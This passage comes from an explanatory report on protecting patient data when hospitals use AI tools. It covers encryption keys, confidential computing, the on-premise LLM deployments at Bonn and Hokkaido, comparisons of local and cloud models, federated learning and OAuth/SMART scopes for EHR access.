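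Customer-held keys protect stored data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* and Anthropic's terms both offer some customers control of their own encryption keys. If the hospital withdraws its key, stored prompts and any backups that use the same key become unreadable. Storing the key apart from the data also matters after a theft because, according to HHS, encrypted PHI loses its exemption from breach notification if the thief also takes the key. The protection is weaker while the key is in use, because the vendor's software can usually retrieve it to read a file. OpenAI was developing an arrangement that would go further by leaving its staff without a copy of the key. Fetching a key adds very little to the several seconds a model takes to answer a request. The larger risk is that a hospital could lose the key and, with it, the only record of what the model read.

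Neither protection covers the prompt while the model is reading it. AWS notes in a blog post about AI agents that encrypting stored data does not protect PHI being processed in memory. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor and the AI chip create a sealed area that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. Before sending a prompt, the hospital's software requests from the hardware a signed statement of which program is running in that area, a step called attestation. If the statement matches the approved program, the software encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can open it. The model reads the prompt there, and its answer is encrypted before it leaves.

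Confidential computing can stop a cloud administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, from reading prompts in memory. It doesn't help if the approved program itself writes prompts to an ordinary log, so someone has to inspect that program and every update to it. The hardware can also have flaws. In 2025, academic researchers defeated such protections on Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. Tests on Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip have typically found that language models run less than 10% slower in this mode, which would add less than two seconds to a discharge summary that takes 20 seconds. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip, so a long chart that needs a lot of calculation is slowed by a smaller percentage.

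Confidential computing would probably not exempt the cloud company from HIPAA. OCR's guidance does not discuss it, but a company that runs a sealed model still receives PHI on the hospital's behalf, much like one that stores encrypted files without the key. The hospital would still need a BAA with the tool vendor, and the companies further down the chain would still need their own BAAs.

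## What does running the model inside the hospital achieve?

A hospital that runs the model on its own computers discloses nothing to a model company, so it needs no contract with one and has no outside prompt log. The model company and its cloud supplier both drop out of the example hospital's chain, but the other companies may stay. The EHR vendor still hosts the patient records, and if the tool vendor's engineers can log in to the hospital's server to fix faults, the hospital will generally still need a BAA with that vendor.

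HIPAA does not require hospitals to run models locally, though medical papers often suggest that it does. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, 2026) states that because dental notes contain PHI, "extraction must run locally". Some institutions may require this, but a BAA would allow the same work in the cloud. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such a contract is an option. It argues that many organisations lack the lawyers, IT staff and budget for one, but a local system also needs IT staff.

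A hospital that runs the model itself still has every Security Rule duty, and it takes over work that a cloud company would have done. According to Kazemzadeh and colleagues, this work includes packaging, monitoring and upgrading the model and tuning its performance. If nobody installs a security fix, the server stays open to attack. An employee with too much access can still read other people's prompts, and an intruder already in the hospital's network may reach the model's log more easily than a log in a vendor's data centre.

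A model run inside the hospital stays the same until the hospital changes it, which is an advantage unrelated to privacy. Vendors withdraw versions of cloud models within months, and the hospital then has to test the replacement, as Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*.

### The radiology system in Bonn

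University Hospital Bonn in Germany offers its more than 10,000 employees a language model that runs entirely on one server in its data centre. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe its "isolation-first" design in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*. They assumed that an attacker might take over part of the software, and built the system so that the compromised part could not send data out.

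The model runs on the server's eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. A radiologist's request first reaches a proxy, a program that accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The proxy passes the request to Open WebUI, an open-source chat page that also manages user accounts. Open WebUI sends the prompt to vLLM, an open-source program that runs the model and returns the answer by the same path. Separate software monitors performance.

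Each program runs in its own container, which isolates it from the rest of the server. The chat page and vLLM share an internal network with no route to the outside. The hospital can allow exceptions, for example to let the chat page check passwords against the staff directory, but only for connections to fixed addresses inside the hospital. The server's firewall enforces these limits from outside the containers, so an attacker who controlled the chat page would have to break out of its container to change them. The team also wrote automated tests that try to reach the internet from inside the system. If a forbidden connection becomes possible, the system shuts the containers down.

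These precautions matter because most of the software in a "local" system comes from outside the hospital. Model files and any of the open-source components around them can contain hidden malicious code. On an ordinary hospital server, such code could read prompts and send them to its author. In Bonn, it might still read them but could not send them out.

Running the model inside the hospital does not control what people with access do with patient data. A radiologist can copy an answer into an email, and an administrator may be able to read stored chats. Nowak and colleagues warn that stored chats and logs still need access controls and retention limits.

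### Approval and the pilot

Five bodies in the hospital had to agree before radiologists could enter reports with patients' identifiers left in.

| Body | What it did or required |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Approved the funding and operation |
| Data protection officer | An assessment of data flows and safeguards, and a 30-day limit on stored chats |
| Information security officer | A live audit and a document on the software and its security |
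| Works council (staff representatives) | Voluntary use, and no usage statistics for monitoring employees |
| Compliance department | Human oversight, and a training course before anyone could log in |

Running the model locally changes who can read the prompts, but it does not by itself mean they are deleted sooner, because the 30-day limit matches how long several cloud companies keep misuse logs by default. To meet the Security Rule's audit duty, an American hospital would also have to interpret the works council's condition narrowly, for example by keeping security logs and promising not to use them to judge staff performance.

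The pilot lasted one week in July 2025 and used DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used ten ready-made prompts in their daily work whenever they found them useful. They then rated each prompt they had used and reported critical errors, meaning false statements or omissions that could have harmed a patient if uncorrected.

| Task | Users | Median quality, 0–10 | Users who reported a critical error |
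|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a text | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Applying radiology guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Restructuring a CT report | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Reviewing a report's content | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Drafting a report's conclusion | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |

The remaining tasks were emails, follow-up reports and plain-language versions for patients. Each had five to seven users, none of whom reported a critical error.

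Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks a text than when it produces new content, such as a conclusion from a list of findings. The pattern is plausible, but the samples are tiny, and the best rating came from two people. Even if none of seven users reports an error, up to about a third of users could still encounter one. The radiologists also reported only errors they noticed, and no independent panel reread the outputs. A discharge summary would probably be one of the riskier tasks, because the model has to decide which events of the stay mattered.

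The median wait for the first piece of an answer was about three seconds. The model then produced about 25 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and users gave its speed 7 out of 10. The server never had more than two requests at once, so the pilot is a poor guide to how it would perform with thousands of users. The discharge tool would need much less capacity than that. If each draft required 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning that such models write before they answer, it would take 80 seconds to produce, and 55 drafts a day would keep the server busy for about 73 minutes.

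The monitoring software detected no connection to the outside during the week. This is good evidence that the barriers worked in ordinary use, but not that they would stop a skilled attacker. The pilot did not connect DeepSeek-R1 to the EHR or compare it with a cloud model.

*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* describes a newer system, LLENS, which has run on the closed network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan since 14 September 2026. Its model, Kimi K2.6, has about a trillion parameters and can search documents, write and run code in a sealed area without network access, and return finished files. On 180 questions about hospital manuals, billing rules and clinical guidelines, it answered 97.2% correctly when it could search for itself and 81.3% when it received the results of one fixed search. The development team wrote the questions, and none concerned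 a patient. The hospital is still building the connection to its EHR, so staff have to export files first. LLENS also uses a modified copy of Open WebUI, so its developers have to add later security fixes themselves.

### How far behind are local models?

The only models hospitals can run inside the hospital are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available only through the cloud. Several tests in 2026 compared both kinds on the same clinical work.

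*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 750 audit questions about real, de-identified hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) measures how often models agreed with a clinician who checked 50 discharge summaries for completeness. In *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026), models summarised artificial charts. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored decisions about 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat, and *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) covers cancer decisions more broadly. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used 207 published radiology cases. *BioStudyBench*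 (2026) includes the newest models, but its 25 tasks involve analysing biomedical research data, which is further from hospital notes.

| Test | Top cloud model | Large open-weight model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CareTransition-Audit*, April 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, 81.4% | DeepSeek V3, 74.3% | Nemotron 49B, 71.9% |
| Chatrath and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.5, 76.1% | GLM-5.2, 73.6% | – |
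| *A collective capability boundary*, August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.372 | GLM-5.1, 0.325 | – |
| Park and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.550 | Kimi 2.5, 0.532 | Gemma 3 27B, 0.385 |
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.1, 85.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 74.3 | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, 29.8 |
| *BioStudyBench*, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 94.7% | GLM 5.3, 81.3% | Qwen3.8 27B, 56.0% |
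| Munim and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.8% | DeepSeek-R1, 81.6% | Gemma 4 31B, 86.5% |

The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The large models in the third column have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and a hospital could run them only on a server like those in Bonn or Hokkaido.

A cloud model leads in every row, but the size of the lead depends on the task and on which models were current. Kimi 2.5 came within 0.018 of Claude Opus 4.6, but on charts that Kimi 2.5 had helped to write. The audit test instead favors cloud models, since three of them, including GPT-5.5, produced nearly all the reference answers. GPT-5.5 also judged whether answers relied on a forbidden shortcut, such as ruling out an infection with no test result. When Chatrath and colleagues counted only correct answers reached without such shortcuts, GPT-5.5's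 lead over GLM-5.2 grew from 2.5 points to 6.5.

Small models had their best result on the radiology cases. Gemma 4 31B beat the much larger but older DeepSeek-R1, and training on similar cases raised the score of another small model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 84.1% to 87.9%. But each question came with a list of possible diagnoses and a tidy case history, which a hospital chart does not provide.

Small models are much better at finding facts than at deciding what to do about them. When Zhang and colleagues tested how well models plan initial examinations, HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 93.1 for using the key evidence in the record, close to GPT-5.1's 94.3. But it scored only 37.3 for the quality of its decisions, compared with 96.7 for GPT-5.1. Park and colleagues found a similar contrast with Gemma 3 27B. About 80% of the top five chart passages it picked out were relevant, compared with 83% for the best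 model, but its summaries were far worse.

Extracting facts from clinical notes suits a small local model. Chuang and colleagues had ten small models pull 19 kinds of fact, such as medicines, allergies and gum-disease stage, from 1,000 dental notes. The best was Qwen2.5-14B, which they had trained further on 200 other notes. It scored 0.864 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. About 95% of the facts it extracted were right, but it missed about 21% of those in the notes. The same training method lowered Gemma 2 9B's F1 from 0.624 to 0.020. The study shows that local extraction can work, but it did not test a cloud model for comparison, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by running the model locally.

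Mansuri and colleagues did make that comparison, for the narrower task of labelling how recent a brain bleed is from a head-CT report. On 100 reports, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.667 without further training and 0.845 after training on 2,000 real reports. GPT-4o, a cloud model from 2024, scored 0.850. Training Gemma on synthetic reports from GPT-4o gave no improvement. The local model's success still depended partly on the cloud, because the researchers removed identifiers from the 2,000 real reports and then used GPT-4o to label them. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), several local models found facts in patient records accurately but made some clinically significant errors.

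Results for discharge summaries are less encouraging. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) checked each fact in generated summaries against the records given to the model. The records supported only 65.4% of the facts from a general-purpose model, apparently Llama 3.3 70B, and 63.5% of those from a medically specialised one. An even larger share of the facts in physicians' own summaries was missing from those records, probably because physicians also draw on conversations and decisions from the day of discharge. Physicians know where their added facts came from, but a model may have made its own up. The example hospital should test any local model on its own past discharges, and repeat the comparison with a cloud model whenever it considers changing either.

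### How much memory does a model need?

GPU memory usually decides which models a hospital can run. A rough rule is:

memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working space

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB to store them. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts this to 35 GB. This rounding, called quantisation, usually reduces accuracy slightly, so the hospital should test the rounded version that it will run.

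Most of the working space holds intermediate results for the text that the model is processing, and the model adds more with every token. For each token, Llama 3.3 70B stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers in each of its 80 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to about 0.33 MB. If the notes and test results from one hospital stay fill 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, their intermediate results take up 2.6 GB.

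| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Weights and one request of 8,000 tokens | 143 GB | 38 GB |
| Weights and ten such requests at once | 166 GB | 61 GB |

The software needs a few more gigabytes. With 4-bit weights, the discharge tool could serve one physician on a 48 GB GPU, or ten at once on an 80 GB GPU. With 16-bit weights, two 80 GB GPUs could handle one request but not ten at once. A chart of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 GB of working space, which is more than the 4-bit weights take up, so the hospital has a practical reason to send the model only the relevant part.

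The two live systems fit the rule fairly well. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters would take 671 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than the 640 GB on the Bonn server, so the team had to compress the model further. At 4 bits it needs about 336 GB. Kimi K2.6 should need about 514 GB at 4 bits, but its files take up 595 GB, probably because developers keep some parameters at higher precision. The LLENS server has 1,128 GB of memory. It accepts 16 requests at once, but its working space holds 695,195 tokens, enough for only two requests of the maximum length.

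Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which helps it produce about 120 tokens a second for a single user. All of its parameters must still be in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

A hospital with modest hardware can get more accurate answers from a small model by giving it more time to reason. Alkiek and colleagues ran Qwen 3.5 4B, whose weights take up about 8 GB at 16 bits, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It got 78.8% right when it answered directly, in about 10 seconds, and 86.2% when it reasoned first, in 81 seconds. They then trained it to predict whether its answers were correct, so that it reasoned only when a quick answer seemed likely to be wrong. This version scored 85.7% in an average of 33 seconds. It can also pass a question to a person when it predicts that its answer will be wrong, which is useful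 in a hospital that has no cloud model to fall back on.

### Training a shared model without pooling records

Training a model locally raises a different problem, because one hospital may have too few patients with a given condition. Federated learning gets round this without moving any records. A coordinator, which may be one of the hospitals or an outside company, runs the training in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends every hospital the current weights.
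2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a short time.
3. Each hospital sends back its update, meaning the change in every weight.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, gives more influence to hospitals with more records, and adds the average to the shared weights.

Suppose hospital A has 20,000 records and hospitals B and C have 10,000 each, and one of the model's weights starts at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.54 at A and 0.48 at B, and leaves it unchanged at C, so the updates are +0.04, −0.02 and 0. A's update counts for half because A has half the records, and the others count for a quarter each. The average is 0.02 − 0.005 + 0 = 0.015, so the next round starts from 0.515. The hospitals repeat this for every weight, over many rounds.

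During the COVID-19 pandemic, twenty institutions trained a shared model without pooling their patient records. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which was trained on 16,148 cases and used vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays to predict how much oxygen a patient would need 24 and 72 hours after arriving in the emergency department. The model's average score across the sites was more than 0.92 (0.5 is chance), 16% higher than that of the models each site had trained alone. This is strong evidence that sharing updates is better than working alone, especially for sites with few severe cases. The study did not compare the model with one trained on pooled records, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the hospitals gave up by keeping their data apart.

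With large language models, the size of the updates becomes a problem. A full update to a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 140 GB for each hospital in each round. Hospitals can avoid such large updates by freezing the model and training a small set of extra weights, as Mansuri et al. and Chuang et al. did on single machines.

### What updates reveal, and what secure aggregation hides

An update can reveal the patient records used to compute it, because those records determine how the weights change. In the simplest case, a hospital trains for one step on one patient, and the model's first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. The change in each weight then equals the change in the constant multiplied by the input. If the constant changes by −0.02 and the weight for potassium changes by −0.062, anyone who sees the update can divide −0.062 by −0.02 to find that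 the patient's potassium was 3.1.

Real updates average over many patients and steps, which blurs this calculation, but attackers have other methods. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes an attack that starts with random data, calculates the update it would produce, and adjusts the data until that update matches the real one. The attack recovered recognisable images and parts of sentences. It works best on small batches, so a hospital with only a few patients who have a rare disease is most at risk.

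Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing any single hospital's update. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known method in 2017. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example above, the weighted updates are 0.020, −0.005 and 0. Suppose A and B agree on 7.3, A and C on 2.1, and B and C on 4.0:

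| Hospital | Weighted update | Random numbers | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | + 7.3 + 2.1 | 9.420 |
| B | −0.005 | − 7.3 + 4.0 | −3.305 |
| C | 0 | − 2.1 − 4.0 | −6.100 |
| Total | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |

The coordinator gets the correct total and learns almost nothing about each hospital's update. If a hospital loses its connection partway through, its random numbers no longer cancel, so the full method lets the remaining hospitals reconstruct what is missing.

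The total can still reveal information about a single hospital's update. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the model from memorising patient records, so hospitals may still need differential privacy. Hiding individual updates makes it harder to notice a participant that sends harmful ones, whether on purpose or because of a faulty data feed.

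Federated learning is still subject to HIPAA even though the records stay on site. If a model update could reveal an identifiable patient's potassium level, the hospital should treat the update as PHI and follow the usual rules on purposes and contracts before sending it to an outside coordinator. The example hospital does not need federated learning to draft discharge summaries, because a published model can already do that. It would have a better reason to join a federation for, say, a sepsis alert for transplant patients if it treats only a few dozen of them a year.

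## How does OAuth decide which records an AI system can open?

Wherever the model runs, the discharge tool first has to get the patient's record from the EHR. The hospital could give the tool a service account, which would need access to the chart of every patient going home. Or the tool could use the access of the physician who requests the draft, limited to one chart and a few minutes. OAuth 2.0 supports both, and its health-care profile, SMART App Launch, covers the second. Health Level Seven (HL7), the standards body that maintains FHIR, also publishes SMART App Launch.

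OAuth gives the tool a token with limited access, so the physician doesn't have to share her EHR password. With her password, the tool could do anything she can do. Oracle's *Authorization Framework*, a guide for developers who connect to Oracle's EHR, points out that a hospital cannot restrict a program that holds the user's own password.

### One launch, step by step

The process in HL7's *App Launch* starts with a one-time registration. The vendor registers the discharge tool with the EHR's authorisation server, the part of the EHR that issues credentials, and lists the fixed web addresses where the tool starts and receives replies. The authorisation server will later send codes only to a listed address, so an impostor cannot have them sent elsewhere. Because the tool runs on a server whose files outsiders cannot read, it can also register a key or password to prove its identity. An app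 that runs entirely in a browser cannot keep such a secret, because its users could extract it.

The launch begins when the physician clicks on the tool while the pneumonia patient's chart is open. The EHR opens the tool in a browser window and passes it the address of the FHIR server and a launch ID that identifies this session and chart. The physician does not have to search for the patient again, so she is less likely to pick the wrong one.

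In the next step, discovery, the tool fetches a public settings file from the FHIR server to find out where to request authorisation. An attacker could launch the tool with the address of a fake FHIR server whose settings file points to the hospital's real authorisation server. The tool would then obtain a genuine token and send it to the fake server. To prevent this, the tool must name the FHIR server it will send the token to, and the authorisation server rejects the request if the name is wrong.

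The tool then sends the physician's browser to the authorisation server with a random value and a list of the scopes it is requesting. The server applies the hospital's policy, may prompt the physician for approval, and sends the browser back with the same random value and an authorisation code that usually expires within about a minute. The tool rejects the reply if the value doesn't match, which prevents an attacker from inserting a code from their own session into the physician's. HL7 requires the value to have at least 122 bits of randomness.

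Because the code travels through the browser, a malicious program on the same computer might copy it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes the copy useless. Before asking for the code, the tool invents a long random secret *v* and sends the server only

*c* = SHA-256(*v*).

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody has a practical way to work out *v* from *c*. To redeem the code, the tool must send *v*, and the server checks that it produces the same *c*. A thief who has copied both the code and *c* still can't redeem the code without *v*. HL7 requires PKCE for every SMART app and forbids a simpler variant in which *c* is the same as *v*.

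The tool contacts the authorisation server directly to exchange the code for an access token. The reply also contains the token's lifetime, the scopes granted and the patient's ID. Anyone who holds the token can use it, so a short lifetime limits the damage if it leaks. HL7 recommends a lifetime of at most an hour. Oracle's tokens normally last 570 seconds. The example tokens in the developer guide from Epic, the largest American EHR vendor (no relation to the privacy group EPIC), last 54 or 60 minutes.

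The tool uses the token to request FHIR resources. For each request, the FHIR server checks that the token has not expired, that its scopes cover the resource and that it was meant for this server. Resources sometimes link to other servers, and HL7 warns apps not to send their token to those servers, which could steal it.

When the access token expires, the tool needs a refresh token to get another without a new launch. Refreshing can never add permissions. Under the `online_access` scope, it works only while the physician is logged in. Under `offline_access`, it works after she logs out, and at Oracle it can continue indefinitely unless someone revokes the refresh token or the app doesn't use it for more than three months. The discharge tool reads the chart once and drafts a summary within a minute or two, so it needs neither scope. A hospital should ask why a vendor wants `offline_access`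 for a tool like this.

An AI system can keep opening records for a short time after its access is revoked. Oracle cancels refresh tokens at once but cannot directly cancel an access token, which works until it expires. With a 570-second token, that gap is under ten minutes. Epic lets hospitals make tokens last longer, for example four hours, but advises against it.

If the physician opens another patient's chart while the tool is running, SMART does not notify the tool. This is a clinical risk because she could be looking at the new patient's chart alongside the previous patient's draft. The tool should therefore show the patient's name prominently above every draft.

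### Patient, user and system scopes

A scope begins with a word that determines whose records the program can open:

| Scope | Records it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Observations of the patient in the open chart | Discharge tool |
| `user/Observation.rs` | Observations of every patient the user may see | A physician's dashboard for her ward |
| `system/Observation.rs` | Observations of every patient the hospital has approved for the program | Sepsis alert |

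The middle of the scope identifies a FHIR resource, and the ending sets what the program may do with it. Version 1 of the syntax has only three endings, `.read`, `.write` and `.*`, the last of which allows both reading and writing. A draft of version 2 in HL7's *Scopes and Launch Context* uses letters for create, read, update, delete and search, so `.read` becomes `.rs` and `.write` becomes `.cud`.

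If the discharge tool files its drafts in the EHR, it needs only `patient/DocumentReference.c`, which lets it add a document. The broader `.write` scope could also let it alter or delete existing ones. Even the narrower scope would let it add any kind of document, not just discharge summaries. If the physician copies the draft into the chart herself, the tool needs no write permission.

A scope cannot give an app more access than its user has. *Authorization Scopes*, a guide from Greenway Health, another EHR vendor, describes scopes as permissions that the app requests from the user. When the user is a physician, the app can therefore open a record only if all of these allow it: the scopes in the app's registration, the scopes it requested, the scopes the server granted, and the physician's own rights.

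### The whole chart or only the laboratory results

Version 2 can also restrict a scope to part of a resource type. The scope `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` covers laboratory results but no other observations. (The full version includes the web address of the list that defines "laboratory".) It is far narrower than the version 1 scope `patient/*.read`, in which the asterisk stands for every resource type:

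| In the pneumonia patient's record | `patient/*.read` | Laboratory results only |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium and other routine results | Yes | Yes |
| HIV, pregnancy and drug tests | Yes | Yes |
| Vital signs | Yes | No |
| Social history, such as smoking | Yes | No |
| Diagnoses, allergies and medication orders | Yes | No |
| Clinical notes from any year | Yes | No |
| Address and date of birth | Yes | No |
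| Resource types the EHR adds later | Yes | No |

The scope in the last row also covers data added after the patient approves it. HL7 gives the example of a server that holds only demographic details when a patient approves an app with an asterisk in its scope. If the server later adds genetic data, the patient's approval covers that too.

The second row shows that a narrow scope can still reveal very sensitive facts, because an HIV test is a laboratory result. Categories can also overlap. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, part of its US guide to FHIR, warns that a category scope returns everything in that category, even items that also belong to another.

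Neither scope suits the discharge tool, which needs the patient's demographic details, the dates of the stay, diagnoses, allergies, medication orders, laboratory results, vital signs and notes. A separate scope for each would block access to insurance details, questionnaires, family members' records and much else. This would help the hospital meet the minimum necessary standard.

Clinical notes are the hardest of these records to restrict. Version 8.0.1 of HL7's US guide requires servers to offer category scopes for diagnoses and observations but only recommends one for clinical notes. Even that scope would cover all the patient's clinical notes, including old ones about marriage counselling. The version 2 syntax could restrict a scope by date or any other field that FHIR allows searches on, but a hospital cannot count on an EHR to support this.

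The tool can still limit its requests to notes from the current hospital stay if the EHR sends it that stay's ID at launch. But its token would also work for older notes, so the hospital has to check the EHR's log to confirm that the tool never requests them.

### Unattended programs and bulk export

Some programs, such as sepsis alerts, have to run without a physician launching them. HL7's *Backend Services* describes another OAuth route for programs that run without a user. One of its examples is a service that monitors the laboratory results of everyone currently in hospital and sends alerts.

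The program proves its identity with a pair of keys, keeping the private key and registering the public key with the EHR. The hospital decides in advance which data the program may read. To log in, the program writes a short statement identifying itself, signs it with the private key and sends it to the authorisation server. The server verifies the signature with the public key and issues a token. Each statement works only once, and Epic accepts it for no more than five minutes. The private key never leaves the program's server, which is an advantage over a password that the program has to send each time.

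HL7 says these tokens should last no more than five minutes and should not come with refresh tokens, because the program can sign a new statement instead. The example token in Epic's guide lasts an hour, and Epic acknowledges that its version differs from HL7's in some respects.

The same route supports bulk export, which hospitals use for analytics and for training models. It is faster than fetching 20,000 charts one resource at a time. The hospital defines a group, such as everyone discharged in 2026, and the program asks for the group's data in a single request. The EHR prepares files in the background, sorted by resource type, and the program downloads them when they are ready. The program can limit its request to certain resource types or to data that has changed since a given date. For example, an analyst measuring how many sepsis alerts were false might need observations, diagnoses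 and the dates of each stay, but no notes.

Vendors may also suggest system access for convenience. The discharge tool could then prepare all 55 of the day's drafts before breakfast, saving each physician perhaps a minute of waiting per patient. But it would need a permanent credential that opens any inpatient's chart. The time saved does not seem to justify that access unless physicians find the wait a real obstacle.

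### What a thief can do with each credential

The damage from a theft depends on how many charts the credential opens and how long it works.

| Stolen credential | Charts it opens | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Token with patient scopes | One | Usually ten minutes to an hour |
| Token with user scopes | All that the user may see | Usually ten minutes to an hour |
| Token with system scopes | All that the program may see | Five minutes if the EHR follows HL7 |
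| Private key of a backend program | All that the program may see | Until someone disables it |

The private key is the most dangerous credential to lose because whoever holds it can keep getting new tokens. Suppose a chart takes ten requests to download and the EHR answers 20 requests a second. A thief with one five-minute system token could take 600 charts. With the private key, he could take 100,000 charts in under 14 hours, one for every discharge from the example hospital over five years. Bulk export might be faster. A stolen token from the physician's launch would expose only the pneumonia patient's records.

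Epic lets a cloud-based app use one private key for all its hospital customers, provided the vendor does not copy the key. Anyone who stole that key could log in as the app at every one of those hospitals. Epic also lets a vendor register a different key for each hospital, and the example hospital should ask for its own.

Attackers have already stolen OAuth tokens on a large scale outside health care. In August 2025, Google's threat-intelligence team reported that attackers had taken tokens from Drift, an AI chat product owned by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The attackers did not need to break into Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine.

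Epic can store an app's public keys for up to 29 hours, so it might keep accepting a stolen key for more than a day after the vendor withdraws it. The hospital should therefore disable the app in its own EHR before the vendor replaces the key. Epic advises developers to keep private keys in a protected key store or a security chip to make theft harder.

### What OAuth does not control

OAuth does not check the purpose of a request. The discharge tool's request for a potassium result looks the same whether the vendor will use the result to draft a summary or to train its next model. Some networks that exchange records between organisations require the requester to state a purpose, but the holder of the records largely has to trust that statement. In 2024, Epic cut off some customers of Particle Health, a data-exchange company, because it suspected them of falsely claiming to be treating patients.

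Scopes also cannot select sentences within a note. If a physician mentions an abortion in one line of a long admission note, a tool with permission to read the note receives that line. The hospital could filter the text before the tool gets it, but a filter makes the same kinds of errors as software that removes identifiers.

OAuth doesn't control a record after the AI tool has received it. If the tool's token expires or is revoked, the tool can't fetch more data, but the copies in its search index and log remain.

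SMART also leaves some of HIPAA's security measures to the hospital. HL7 states that the profile does not cover user login, session time-outs, audits, records of disclosures, or which records a physician may see.

### Roles, sensitivity labels and emergency override

Hospitals usually decide who can see which records through role-based access, which gives each type of employee a standard set of rights. For example, a physician can read notes and a billing clerk can read charges. If the clerk launches the discharge tool, it may request the same scopes as it does for the physician, but the EHR should return only what the clerk is allowed to see. This works only if the tool uses the clerk's access. A tool with its own service account would have to check roles itself.

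Roles are too broad to protect one sensitive record, so FHIR also lets a hospital attach a sensitivity label, such as "restricted", to a resource. The EHR can then withhold restricted resources from any program that lacks special permission, even when the program's scope covers them. The hospital could use such labels to withhold the pneumonia patient's addiction-clinic notes.

Staff or software must apply the labels. Software can easily label every note from one clinic, but it may miss a mention of methadone in a surgeon's note. A label also normally applies to the whole resource, so the hospital would have to withhold the entire surgical note to hide that one word. The patient's medication orders would still list methadone unless the hospital labelled those too.

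In an emergency, a physician may need a chart that her role or a label would normally keep her from opening. HIPAA's Security Rule requires a procedure for emergency access. Many EHRs offer an override, often called "break the glass", that opens the record after the physician gives a reason. The EHR logs the access for someone to review.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that staff at a Norwegian hospital used the override too often for it to count as an exception. The log was also too large, and the reasons in it too vague, to audit for misuse. The study is twenty years old, but an AI tool that could use the override by itself would make the log even longer.

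The discharge tool should therefore never be able to break the glass. It is harder to decide what should happen when the physician breaks the glass herself and then launches the tool. If the tool inherits her emergency access, restricted notes go into a prompt and perhaps to a vendor. If it doesn't, the draft may omit the reason for the emergency. SMART doesn't specify which should happen, so the hospital has to choose. It is probably safer to keep the restricted notes out of the tool and warn the physician that the draft is incomplete.

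### How far EHR vendors support narrow scopes

Both large vendors now accept the version 2 syntax. Epic added it in its August 2024 release, and hospitals on older releases still get version 1. Oracle followed in January 2025 (Hong, 2025, *Support for new SMART App Launch v2.0.0 features*). Apps already registered with Oracle stayed on version 1, and their developers have to register again to use version 2. An older AI tool may therefore still have the broader permissions it started with.

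Oracle supports category limits on scopes only for diagnoses and observations, the two resource types for which federal certification rules require them. Its guide describes the feature mainly as a choice for patients, who can, for example, share only some diagnoses when an app asks for all of them. A hospital that wants to set the same limit on a tool for physicians should ask Oracle whether that is possible. Epic must support the same category scopes for US certification, but a hospital should test them there too.

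Oracle does not support the asterisk, so an app cannot request `patient/*.read` there. An app can still request broad access, but the request is more visible. A sample request that Tonelli (2025) posted on Oracle's developer forum, in *SMART V2 Scopes Are Not Returned Despite Requesting, SMART V1 Works Fine*, listed 71 separate data scopes, covering almost everything from allergies to appointment slots.

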